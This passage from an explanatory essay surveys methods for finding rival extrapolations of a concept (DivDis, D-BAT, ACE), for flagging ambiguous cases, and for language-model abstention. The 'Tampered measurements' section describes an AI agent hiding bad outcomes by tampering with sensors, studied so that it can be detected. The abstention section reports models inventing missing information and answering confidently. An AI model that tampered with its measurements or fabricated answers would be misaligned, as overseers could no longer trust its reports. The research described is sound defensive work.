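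With the penalty, a set of 32 classifiers included some that used the first picture, some that used the second, and likewise for the other two. The best scores were 95.6% on digits, 81.8% on house numbers, 69.2% on clothing and 61.1% on photos, compared with 99.7%, 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7% for networks that had only one informative picture to learn from. The gains were smaller on the more realistic task of recognising what people in photographs are doing when the background also indicates the activity. The best classifier on that task improved from 64.9% to 67.1%.

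This method has the advantage of needing no data from the new setting. But without that data, it can't identify which differences between classifiers will matter there, so it has to produce many. Teney and colleagues don't guarantee that a useful one will be among them. They warn that a small set may contain classifiers that mix the intended feature with a spurious one, while a large set may split the intended concept across several classifiers. Their best scores also come from using the test labels to pick the best classifier. This is a fair way to check whether the set contains a good classifier, but it doesn't show that anyone could identify it without those labels.

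### Four photographs of cows and camels

DivDis, Lee and colleagues' method, uses unlabelled data to determine which differences matter. It trains one network with several heads, each a final layer that produces its own answer. Every head has to fit the labels, and each pair has to give nearly independent answers on unlabelled examples from the new setting.

In the running example, the labelled photos show cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose the unlabelled set contains one photo of each combination of animal and background. The table gives the outputs of three possible heads.

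| Unlabelled photo | Animal head | Background head | Opposite of the animal head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | camel |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | cow |

Mutual information measures how much you learn about one head's output from seeing the other's. For heads *f*₁ and *f*₂ it is

*I*(*f*₁; *f*₂) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))],

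where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of photos on which the first head outputs *a* and the second outputs *b*. The animal and background heads produce each of the four possible pairs of outputs once. Each pair therefore has a share of ¼, which equals ½ × ½, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the heads share 0 bits.

Two identical animal heads produce only two pairs, cow–cow and camel–camel, each half the time. The sum is 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. The animal head and its opposite produce only cow–camel and camel–cow, so they also share 1 bit.

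Disagreement alone is therefore the wrong target. The opposite head disagrees with the animal head on all four photos, while the background head disagrees with it on only two. A method that only counted disagreements would select the opposite head, even though it uses the same feature as the animal head and adds no new candidate.

Mutual information has a loophole of its own. A head that outputs "cow" for every unlabelled photo shares 0 bits with any other head. Lee and colleagues therefore add an optional term that keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix *p*(*y*), such as the proportion of cows in the labelled data. The complete loss is

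Σᵢ *L*(*f*ᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*(*f*ᵢ; *f*ⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ *D*(*p*(*ŷ*ᵢ) ‖ *p*(*y*)),

where *L*(*f*ᵢ) is the loss of head *i* on the labels, *p*(*ŷ*ᵢ) is its mix of answers on the unlabelled data, and *D* is Kullback-Leibler divergence. After training, a person labels a few of the photos on which the heads differ most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

Lee and colleagues' main test used Waterbirds, a set of images in which a waterbird or landbird is pasted onto a background of water or land. They removed waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the labelled images, so that bird and background were perfectly correlated, but left them in the unlabelled images. On the worst of the four combinations, DivDis was 82.4% accurate and an ordinary ensemble 34.8%. When they used the extra labels to pick the better member of an ordinary ensemble, accuracy was only 36.0%. This supports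 Armstrong's emphasis on diversifying, because the extra labels hardly helped when neither member had learned the right concept.

Their version of Teney and colleagues' method scored 33.4% on the same test. But it used only two classifiers, and the method does better with dozens.

### Maximum disagreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, did make disagreement the target. Their argument is about the worst case. If the first network is wrong in the new setting, the right rule is some other rule that fits the labels, and it could be as far from the first network as the labels permit. Their method, D-BAT, therefore trains one network in the ordinary way and then trains a second to fit the labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. The second network minimises its loss on the labels plus a weight α times the sum, over unlabelled examples, of

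−log [*p*₁(0) *p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1) *p*₂(0)],

where *p*₁(0) is the probability that the first network assigns to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

The labels are meant to keep the second network from simply giving the opposite of the first network's answers. The second network must classify the labelled cows on grass as cows, and if it can't tell them from the unlabelled cows on grass, it must classify those as cows too. The two networks can then disagree only on the mixed photos. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a simple version of this, in which two binary features both match the label throughout training, the first network follows one of them, and the features differ in every unlabelled example. The best second network then follows the other feature.

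D-BAT works well on artificial tasks where the intended feature and another feature always match in training. On digits whose colour always matched their shape in training, ordinary networks scored 12.3% once the colours became random, and the better of the two D-BAT networks scored 90.2%. On images that join a digit to a photo of a car or a truck, where the network should classify by the photo, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3%. It rose only to 58.0% when the photos in D-BAT's unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things but no cars or trucks, so data from roughly the right setting helps, but much less than data from the setting itself.

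The method can go wrong when the second network finds a way to tell labelled from unlabelled images, perhaps from a difference in how they were collected. The network can then fit the labels with the old feature and reverse its answers on all other images. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that a bad choice of unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut in this way. Larger networks learn such shortcuts more easily, which is one reason the team used values of α as low as one millionth.

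### How often the concepts separate

DivDis and D-BAT each work best at a particular mix rate, the share of unlabelled examples on which the candidate concepts disagree. The four photographs have a mix rate of 50%, and their animal and background heads have 0 bits of mutual information, as DivDis requires.

Now suppose only one photo in ten is mixed, with both animals and both backgrounds still equally common. The correct pair of heads agrees on 90% of the photos, and its mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. DivDis penalises this pair and pushes the heads to disagree about photos where the animal and background match. D-BAT also pushes the heads to disagree on any unmixed photo. If each head gives its answer 99% probability, D-BAT's penalty is about 0.02 on a mixed photo and 3.9 on a photo where the heads rightly agree.

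*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed around this problem, the "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation" (ACE). Armstrong and Gorman are both authors, and their company partly funded the work and has a patent pending on the algorithm.

The user of ACE sets a lower bound on the mix rate, and the heads have to disagree on only that share of the unlabelled data. Suppose the bound is 10% and the network is processing 20 unlabelled photos. ACE picks two, one for each direction of disagreement. To find the first, it multiplies head 1's probability of "cow" by head 2's probability of "camel" for every photo. If head 1 gives a cow on sand a 60% chance of being a cow and head 2 gives it 45%, the product is 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33. For a cow on grass with 98% and 97%, it is 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.03. ACE picks the photo with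 the highest product, here the cow on sand, and trains head 1 to output "cow" for it and head 2 to output "camel". It picks the second photo the same way with the heads' roles swapped, and does not train the heads to disagree on the other 18.

With two heads, the loss on the unlabelled data is

(1/*k*) Σ [−log *p*₁(0) − log *p*₂(1)] + (1/*k*) Σ [−log *p*₁(1) − log *p*₂(0)],

where the first sum covers the *k* examples most likely to get the answers (0, 1), and the second covers the *k* most likely to get (1, 0). The usual loss of both heads on the labelled data is added to this. ACE repeats the selection at every training step, so a small accidental difference between the heads on sandy cows can grow into a confident one. The bound starts at zero and rises gradually to the value that the user chose.

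Training heads to give confident answers also discourages blends. A DivDis head could reduce its mutual information with every other head to zero by giving every unlabelled photo a 50% chance of being a cow. ACE penalises such hedging on the examples it selects. Daniels and colleagues hope that this penalty pushes decision boundaries into the sparse regions between clusters of examples, and that the boundaries of human concepts lie there too.

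They also prove when each loss is proper, meaning that the correct set of concepts gets the lowest possible loss. The table applies their results to two heads and a balanced set of photos.

| Share of mixed photos | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 10% | ACE, bound 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | not proper (0.53 bits) | not proper | proper | not proper |
| 50% | proper (0 bits) | not proper | proper | proper |
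| 100% | not proper (1 bit) | proper | proper | proper |

Wrong answers may tie with the right one under a low bound, even though such a bound looks safe, because being proper only means that no wrong answer beats the right one. Daniels and colleagues note that ordinary training is trivially proper in this sense, since it gives the lowest loss to any set of heads that fits the labels. Lowering the bound reduces the number of examples on which ACE imposes any requirement, so more wrong answers can tie.

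### What ACE achieved

The paper tests the methods on six tasks with a complete correlation. Three are artificial: dots on a plane, digits joined to items of clothing, and digits joined to cars or trucks. The other three are Waterbirds, a set of celebrity portraits in which all the labelled women are blond and all the labelled men dark-haired, and a language task. The language task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and in the labelled data the contradictions are exactly the pairs that contain a negation word. The team varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% and scored the two heads on both the intended and the spurious concept.

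The averages mostly followed the theory. ACE with a 10% bound beat every other method at a mix rate of 10% and did worse as the mix rate rose. ACE with a 50% bound was best from 50% upwards and poor below that. DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%.

Daniels and colleagues also used the original Waterbirds, in which only about 95% of the labelled birds appear on the matching background. These are the accuracies they got when they trained all heads on the bird labels alone.

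| Method | Bird | Background | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's lead over DivDis in the worst group is within the variation between training runs. The two methods differ more clearly in the background column. With the 50% bound, ACE learned two concepts that a person would recognise, while the second DivDis head learned a much rougher version of "background".

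The older methods look weaker here than in their own papers. Pagliardini and colleagues report 88.7% for D-BAT on Waterbirds, and Lee and colleagues report at least 81.0% for DivDis in the worst group. Much of the gap probably comes from tuning. Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled images from the new setting to choose their disagreement weight, and settled on 0.0001. Daniels and colleagues did not use such labels, and gave D-BAT a weight of 0.15. Their approach is fairer if the goal is to cope without those labels, but it means that the results in the table depend on how easy each method is to tune as well as how well it can perform.

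Lee and colleagues argued that accuracy on the original labelled data is a good enough guide for tuning DivDis. Daniels and colleagues reply that this can't work when background and label are completely correlated, because a classifier that uses only the background then also gets every labelled example right. They tune ACE on its total loss over held-out labelled and unlabelled examples, and found that this loss tracked accuracy in the new setting almost perfectly.

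D-BAT has another difficulty because its first network is trained in the ordinary way. If one feature is much simpler than the other, the first network learns the simple one and the second can learn the other. If the features are about equally simple, the first network may learn a blend of them, and a second network trained to disagree with that blend won't isolate either feature any more clearly. When Daniels and colleagues gave one D-BAT head background labels to learn from, the other head's accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%.

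### Tampered measurements

The paper's test on language models is closer to the worries about advanced AI. In measurement tampering, an agent may hide a bad outcome by interfering with the several measurements used to report its success, such as sensor readings. Good measurements across the board are a proxy for a good outcome. The two always matched in the trusted examples, but about 10% of the apparent successes in the untrusted examples were fake.

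Daniels and colleagues trained ACE to separate the two concepts, using small language models of 350 million and about 1 billion parameters. They used two existing benchmarks, one about guarding a diamond in a vault and one made of generated stories. The agent in these benchmarks never tampers when the outcome is good, so the heads can disagree only when the measurements are good and the outcome is bad. The head with the more negative prediction is therefore the one that tracks the outcome, and researchers can identify it without labeling any examples.

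On the diamond task, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method, which had an AUC of 0.985. ACE beat DivDis and the simple baselines on both tasks, most clearly on the stories, but the best existing method outperformed ACE on both. That method learns from untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict one another, a sign of failed tampering. ACE ignored the untrusted measurements, so it may be useful against an agent skilful enough to tamper without causing contradictions, though neither benchmark tests this.

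The result is encouraging because no one had to tell ACE which successes were fake, but its unlabelled data still had to include some fakes. An AI that has never tampered with its sensors provides no such examples, and by the time it tampers with them, the damage may be done.

### Stated limits and neighbouring work

Daniels and colleagues name two basic limitations. The first is that ACE depends heavily on the bound. They suggest training it with many different bounds and choosing the highest one before the held-out loss gets markedly worse. This method gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on realistic images. But it takes many training runs, and they used the true mix rates and test results to pick the cut-off for "markedly worse", so they don't know whether it would work elsewhere.

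The other limitation is that the heads can disagree about irrelevant things. As long as both fit the labels, the loss doesn't require them to disagree about animals and backgrounds. If one head responded to the brightness of the photo instead, the loss could still be low, but the candidates would not include the one people want.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that DivDis, D-BAT and similar methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) modifies D-BAT so that it no longer needs unlabelled data from outside the training distribution.

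Two papers from 2026 address related problems, though neither is a direct successor to ACE. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* aims to remove spurious correlations from a model rather than offer people the rival versions of a concept. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* trains ensembles on questions about which human labellers disagree. It finds that preserving disagreement within the ensemble helps on some data and suppressing it helps on other data, depending on how the labellers disagree.

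### What the unlabelled data decide

All of ACE's experiments used two heads, because each task was built around two concepts. In real data, the number of concepts isn't known in advance. Armstrong told AXRP that the task with two copies of the same digit, one above the other, has hundreds of usable features, because every piece of either digit is enough to tell zeros from ones.

The unlabelled images reduce these hundreds of features to two. The labelled images can't, since every one of the features predicts the labels perfectly. Mismatched pairs in the unlabelled images, such as a zero above a one, leave "top digit" and "bottom digit" as the useful candidates. If the unlabelled images instead combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful candidates would be halves, even with the same labels.

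Lee and colleagues start from the set of all functions whose loss on the labelled distribution is below some small ε. This set is far too large to search, so they treat two functions as the same if they give the same answer on every unlabelled example. This makes the problem manageable, but it gives whoever collects the unlabelled data a lot of influence over which candidates can appear.

Using many heads could also become a problem. ACE selects examples for every possible pattern of disagreement, and *F* heads have 2^*F* − 2 such patterns, which is 2 for two heads, 14 for four and 1,022 for ten. With a fixed number of unlabelled examples, there are soon too few to cover every pattern.

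### When the features never separate

Suppose the undiagnosed X-rays come from the same wards as the diagnosed ones, and in both sets every collapsed lung has a chest drain and no healthy lung does. The lung detector and the drain detector then agree on every image. By Lee and colleagues' definition they are the same function, and no comparison of their outputs on these images can tell them apart.

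The methods that rely on unlabelled data can do harm in this situation. The correct pair of heads shares the maximum amount of information, so DivDis gives it the largest possible penalty, and D-BAT penalises it on every image. ACE with a bound of zero is ordinary training with two heads, but any higher bound will train the heads to disagree about images on which the two concepts agree. The held-out loss might reveal the problem, since it should be higher for every positive bound than for zero, but Daniels and colleagues did not test this case.

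Teney and colleagues' penalty works without unlabelled data, because it compares gradients at the training examples. It could in principle produce a lung detector alongside the drain detector. Without unlabelled data, however, there would be no evidence that the difference between the two mattered, and the lung detector might be one of dozens of classifiers, most of no interest to a radiologist.

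A practical solution for the X-rays is to collect images from patients who haven't had treatment yet. The happiness videos have no equivalent solution, because any unlabelled example would be another video. Armstrong's hope for that case rests on the AI's model of the world. The experiments with DivDis, D-BAT and ACE don't test that hope, because in all of them the candidates disagree about inputs that the network receives.

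## Flagging the ambiguous cases

A lung detector and a drain detector agree on most X-rays, so a hospital that has both only needs to choose between them on the few where they disagree. A deployed system can look for these X-rays using three signals: low confidence, distance from the training data, and disagreement among the candidate extrapolations. The first two are more common because they need only one ordinary classifier.

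### Confidence, distance and disagreement

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and its confidence is the largest of these. The system flags a case if the confidence falls below a threshold.

To measure distance, the system compares the features that the network calculates just before its final layer with those of the training examples. A common choice is Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the case lies from the centre of the nearest class and gives less weight to directions in which the training examples vary a lot.

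To measure disagreement, the system runs all the candidates on the case and compares their answers.

Suppose the hospital's classifier relies on chest drains. The table gives the readings you might expect on three new X-rays.

| New X-ray | Classifier's confidence | Distance from training data | Lung and drain detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lung with a drain, usual scanner | high | small | disagree |
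| Collapsed lung with a drain, unfamiliar scanner | high | large | agree |
| Badly blurred image, usual scanner | low | small | both unsure |

Only the first X-ray is ambiguous, and only checking for disagreement would flag it. The drain is clearly visible, so the classifier confidently and wrongly reports a collapsed lung. The second X-ray looks unlike anything in the archive, but the answer is "collapsed lung" under either concept. The third needs a better picture, and refining the concept wouldn't help.

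One reader of Armstrong's 2020 post suggested, as a human parallel, that people tend to feel surprised and confused when their model of the world has to change, and torn when their goals have splintered. Distance roughly measures surprise, while disagreement is closer to feeling torn.

Disagreement among candidate rules is the signal that fits the definition of ambiguity, but it depends on which rules are on the list. The 32 networks that all learned to use only the digit would have agreed with one another on collages where the digit was misleading, so those collages would not have been flagged. If the list includes rules like "grue", at least two rules on it will disagree about any new case, so every case will be flagged.

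### What out-of-distribution detectors measure

Confidence and distance are also the standard tools for out-of-distribution detection, a simpler task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these tools are poorly suited even to that.

A classifier's confidence measures how strongly it favors one of its known labels over the others. A classifier for cats and dogs has to divide all its probability between those two labels, even for a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has features that the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs, it may get a raw score of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The usual conversion to probabilities turns these scores into e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) = 98% confidence that the picture shows a cat. Low confidence isn't a reliable sign of novelty either, because some ordinary inputs are hard to label.

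Distance-based detection fails for a different reason. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on photos of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out photos of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training didn't require the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in its feature space.

The team then tested how much a better distance measure could achieve. Using four networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, they gave a simple classifier labelled examples of the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector has. On the harder datasets, even this classifier couldn't separate the two cleanly. In another test, they restricted the distance measure to the features most useful for spotting one set of unfamiliar images. The AUC rose by more than 10 percentage points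 on average, but the features that helped with one set could make detection worse on others, so designers would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

According to the paper, larger models, more data and ensembles don't remove the problem. The argument is convincing for classifiers trained only to tell the familiar classes apart, though Li, Lu and colleagues accept that detectors based on them sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. For concept extrapolation, even a perfect detector wouldn't be enough. If no healthy lung in the archive has a drain, the first and second X-rays in the table are both out-of-distribution. The detector would flag both without showing which one makes the concept ambiguous.

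Designers who inspect a classifier with explanation tools may still miss the problem. Some of these tools highlight the parts of an image that influenced an answer. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They recruited 200 people and told only some of them about the possible cues. None of the tools helped the uninformed participants detect that a network relied on a cue. The highlighting tools could also point to a cue that a network didn't use.

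### Learning when to answer "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned disagreement into a formal standard for learning, which they abbreviate to KWIK. The learner starts with a set *H* of hypotheses, and an adversary secretly picks one of them, *h**, as the truth. They then repeat the following steps:

- The adversary picks an input *x*, which can be as unlike the earlier inputs as it likes.
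- The learner outputs either an answer or the symbol ⊥, which means "I don't know".
- If the learner answers, it must be within ε of *h**(*x*). One worse answer fails the whole run, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
- If the learner outputs ⊥, it gets to observe the correct answer, possibly with some noise.

The learner may output ⊥ at most *B*(ε, δ) times in the whole run, so it can't succeed by always declining. Ideally this bound grows only polynomially as the required accuracy and reliability increase.

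If *H* is finite and there is no noise, a simple algorithm meets the standard. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits what it has observed and answers only when they all give the same answer. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, observes the correct answer and discards the hypotheses that were wrong. Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most |*H*| − 1 times.

Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. If there are three regulars, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six hypotheses about who starts the fights and who keeps the peace.

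On the first night only Ann and Bob come. If Cal is the peacemaker there will be a fight, and otherwise there won't, so the hypotheses disagree and the learner outputs ⊥. A fight breaks out, so Cal must be the peacemaker, and either Ann or Bob starts the fights.

If Ann and Cal come next, both remaining hypotheses predict a quiet night, so the learner can answer "no fight" without knowing who starts fights. If Ann then comes alone, the hypotheses give different predictions, and the learner outputs its second ⊥. The night is quiet, so Bob is the instigator, and the learner can predict every future night. The guaranteed maximum was five ⊥s. With 20 regulars, there would be 380 hypotheses and at most 379 ⊥s, while a learner that simply memorised the result for each group of guests might need over a million.

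Another example in the paper shows that an unfamiliar case isn't always ambiguous. An agent travels along roads, each described by three numbers, and the cost of a road is a weighted sum of its numbers. The agent doesn't know the weights. It has used a road with the numbers (1, 1, 1), at a cost of 3, and one with (1, 0, 0), at a cost of 1. It has never used a road with (0, 1, 1), but those numbers are the difference between the first two sets, so the cost must be 3 − 1 = 2. The numbers (0, 0, 1) can't be produced by adding, subtracting or scaling the first two sets, so the agent can't yet determine the cost of a road with those numbers.

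An ordinary regression doesn't make this distinction. It might produce weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit both observations, and estimate that the (0, 0, 1) road costs 1 when it is actually free. The agent would then keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover the one that costs 12.

### When the truth is missing from the list

The KWIK guarantee of accuracy depends on the assumption that *h** is in *H*, which learning theorists call realizability. This assumption fails if, for example, Ann and Bob both start fights and Cal prevents them, because none of the six hypotheses allows for two instigators.

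Ann and Bob come on the first night and there is a fight, which leaves the same two hypotheses as before. Then Ann comes alone and there is another fight, so the only remaining hypothesis is that Ann is the sole instigator. When Bob comes alone, the learner predicts "no fight" and is wrong. It won't correct itself, because it observes the truth only after outputting ⊥, and with one hypothesis left it never outputs ⊥ again.

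This is the formal version of Armstrong's worry that the list may not include the right extrapolation. In his 2020 post, he groups KWIK with AIXI as methods that start from an idealised, complete set of hypotheses, and argues that the hard part is finding the missing feature and deciding what to do about it.

Even when the correct hypothesis is among those the learner considers, avoiding every mistake can require it to answer ⊥ ("I don't know") many times. If the task is to estimate a single probability from noisy yes-or-no observations, the bound on the number of ⊥s is (1 / 2ε²) ln(2 / δ), where ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed chance of exceeding it. To get within 5 percentage points with 95% reliability, the learner may need about 738 ⊥s.

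Some classes of hypotheses are far worse for a KWIK learner. Suppose a rule requires several yes-or-no conditions to all hold, and the learner has to find out which of *n* possible conditions matter. A learner that may guess will make at most *n* + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need a number of ⊥s that grows like 2^(*n*/2). For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes against on the order of a million ⊥s. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies the range between these extremes, where a learner may make some mistakes and also decline some cases.

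### Inductive ambiguity identification

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment, included this problem in a 2014 research agenda under the name inductive ambiguity identification. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a second MIRI agenda, kept the name. The goal is a system that detects cases whose classification the training data leaves largely undetermined, and asks its user about them only when necessary.

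Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old story they call a parable. The US army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, and the network has learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues want a learner to detect that it has no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them. They don't expect it to infer that the army cares about tanks.

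The 2016 agenda sets a high standard, in which a system makes no significant mistakes at all after some initial period. Taylor and colleagues compare several existing methods with this standard:

- Bayesian classifiers keep track of their uncertainty about what matters, but they need the right variables. A classifier with a variable for the relevance of light levels would be unsure about a sunny American tank, and one without it might not be.
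- Active learners pick out examples that would rule out some of their hypotheses and ask people to label them. The usual guarantees assume either very simple hypotheses or future cases that resemble the available ones. The second assumption fails if the Soviets learn about the classifier and start to disguise their tanks.
- Conformal predictors output a set of possible labels that contains the true one, say, 95% of the time. An ambiguous case gets several labels. But a 5% error rate is too high if a single error could be a disaster.

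KWIK comes closest to the standard. With "tank type" and "brightness" as its two hypotheses, a KWIK learner would output ⊥ for the first sunny picture of an American tank. But efficient algorithms exist only for simple cases, such as small finite sets of hypotheses. Researchers have extended KWIK to some cases where the truth isn't among the hypotheses, but the number of questions can then grow exponentially, even for linear rules.

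In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk about MIRI's agenda, Jessica Taylor says that realizability is unrealistic because the actual universe is too big to fit among a system's hypotheses. She describes an attempt to weaken the assumption. Let *P*(*f*) be the probability that an ideal prior would give to a rule *f*, and *Q*(*f*) the probability that the system gives it. The system's prior may be wrong, but it must satisfy *Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*) / *k* for every rule. If *k* is 100, the system must give each rule at least a hundredth of its ideal probability. Taylor reported promising early results for some kinds of learning but hadn't finished the work. The condition still excludes a system that gives the intended concept no weight.

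### Whether language models decline unanswerable questions

A language model can state that a question has no determinate answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 20 models do so, using over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets along with answerable ones. In one example, a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. Other questions have a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern recent events or have no known answer. The category closest to concept extrapolation is underspecified intent, where the user's meaning is unclear.

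The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstaining about equally well on average.

Training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, even though accuracy on answerable questions improved. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. The researchers suspect training rewards models for confident, definite answers. A prompt describing when to abstain helped, though they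 doubt it fixes the underlying weakness.

These were models such as GPT-4o and o1, which are now old. On SQuAD 2.0, a test where some questions can't be answered from the given passage, *SAGE-QA* (2026) reports that frontier models wrongly answered 8.50% to 11.26% of the unanswerable questions. Open-weight models without special training wrongly answered 28.88% to 51.06%. Fine-tuning reduced both wrong answers and needless abstentions. But a missing answer in a short passage is fairly easy to notice, so the frontier models' low error rates may not carry over to cases where the intent is unclear.

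Models also differ in how readily they abstain. In *SAGE-QA*, Gemini matched the reference answer on 283 more of the answerable questions than Claude did, but it also answered 138 more of the unanswerable ones. In *VB* (2026), a test of reasoning about what is visible in images, GPT-5 abstained on 78 of 300 items, Claude Opus 4.5 on 18 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14. With gaps this large on identical items, an abstention reflects the model's threshold for abstaining as much as the question itself.

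The weakness in reasoning models persisted into 2026, at least in smaller ones. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with 83 people. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the people, yet they typically identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. The team then trained several of the smaller models with a reward that penalises reasoning after that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, so training can at least partly correct the problem.

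Two more papers found that models can detect a problem without acting on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", a role that different actresses played in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60–80% of the time. When just given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

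Su and Cardie used older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact figures may be out of date. Most of the models also wrongly classified many clear questions as ambiguous, so making models act on every ambiguity they report isn't enough. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more likely to treat a question as clear, whether or not it was.

Abstention scores also mix ambiguity with ignorance. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) separates them by giving a model three options. The model should ask for clarification if at least two readings of a question lead to different answers that it can reliably give, and abstain if it can't reliably answer under any reading. If it can reliably give only one answer, it should give that one. The healthy lung with a drain resembles the case for clarification, and the blurred X-ray resembles the case for abstention. AbstentionBench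 sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, so a high score on it doesn't show that a model can tell ambiguity from ignorance.

### When ambiguous cases are rare

Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases, of which 100 are ambiguous. Its detector catches 95% of the ambiguous cases, missing five, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That gives 95 correct flags and 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false ones, for a total of 5,090, so about one flag in 54 is correct. If each flag takes a minute to check, a reviewer will spend about 85 hours finding the 95 ambiguous cases.

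The same detector would look excellent on a typical benchmark. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 3,678 (44.7%) are unanswerable. On that set, the detector would raise about 3,494 correct flags and 227 false ones, so 94% of its flags would be correct. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a test with images as well as text, about 45% of the items are unanswerable. AUC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common the ambiguous cases are.

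The false-flag rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the flags in the original example to be correct. Designers could try to achieve this by using two detectors and flagging only the cases that both detect. If each had the same error rates as before and their errors were independent, they would raise about 90 correct flags and 250 false ones. But confidence and distance aren't independent, because the network calculates its confidence from the same features that the distance measure uses. A dog that looks like a cat in those features can cause both detectors to make mistakes.

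The detector in the example may still be worth having, because it reduces the number of cases a person has to check from 100,000 to 5,090 while keeping 95% of the ambiguous ones. The system could ask someone about each flagged case or act cautiously without asking, depending on how burdensome the questions are and how harmful a mistake would be.

### Whether any measure catches every case

The reader who had argued with Armstrong about new inputs and revised models also asked how optimistic he was about detection. The reader wrote that machine learning already had many measures of uncertainty, and that they were great for suppressing all kinds of failures. But the reader added that anyone who expected a 100% guarantee that they would catch every bad situation before it did harm would be disappointed.

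Armstrong didn't claim that a guarantee was possible. He replied that he was thinking more about how to automate navigating these situations. Detection would be part of that process, and it would be a matter of degree.

This is a reasonable answer when the system has some sign of trouble, because it can become more careful as the sign gets stronger. It doesn't help when the right concept is missing from the list and the remaining candidates agree, because the measured ambiguity is then zero. These errors also repeat. The learner that has settled on Ann as the only instigator will be wrong every time Bob comes to the bar alone.

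## Asking for clarification

When a system flags a case as ambiguous, it can ask someone or decide alone. Asking takes up a person's time, so the system needs some idea of how useful the answer would be.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a system has two candidates for its reward function, R1 and R2, and can act in two ways. The risky act scores 10 if the designers meant R1 and −50 if they meant R2. The safe act scores 4 either way. The system gives R1 a probability of 70%.

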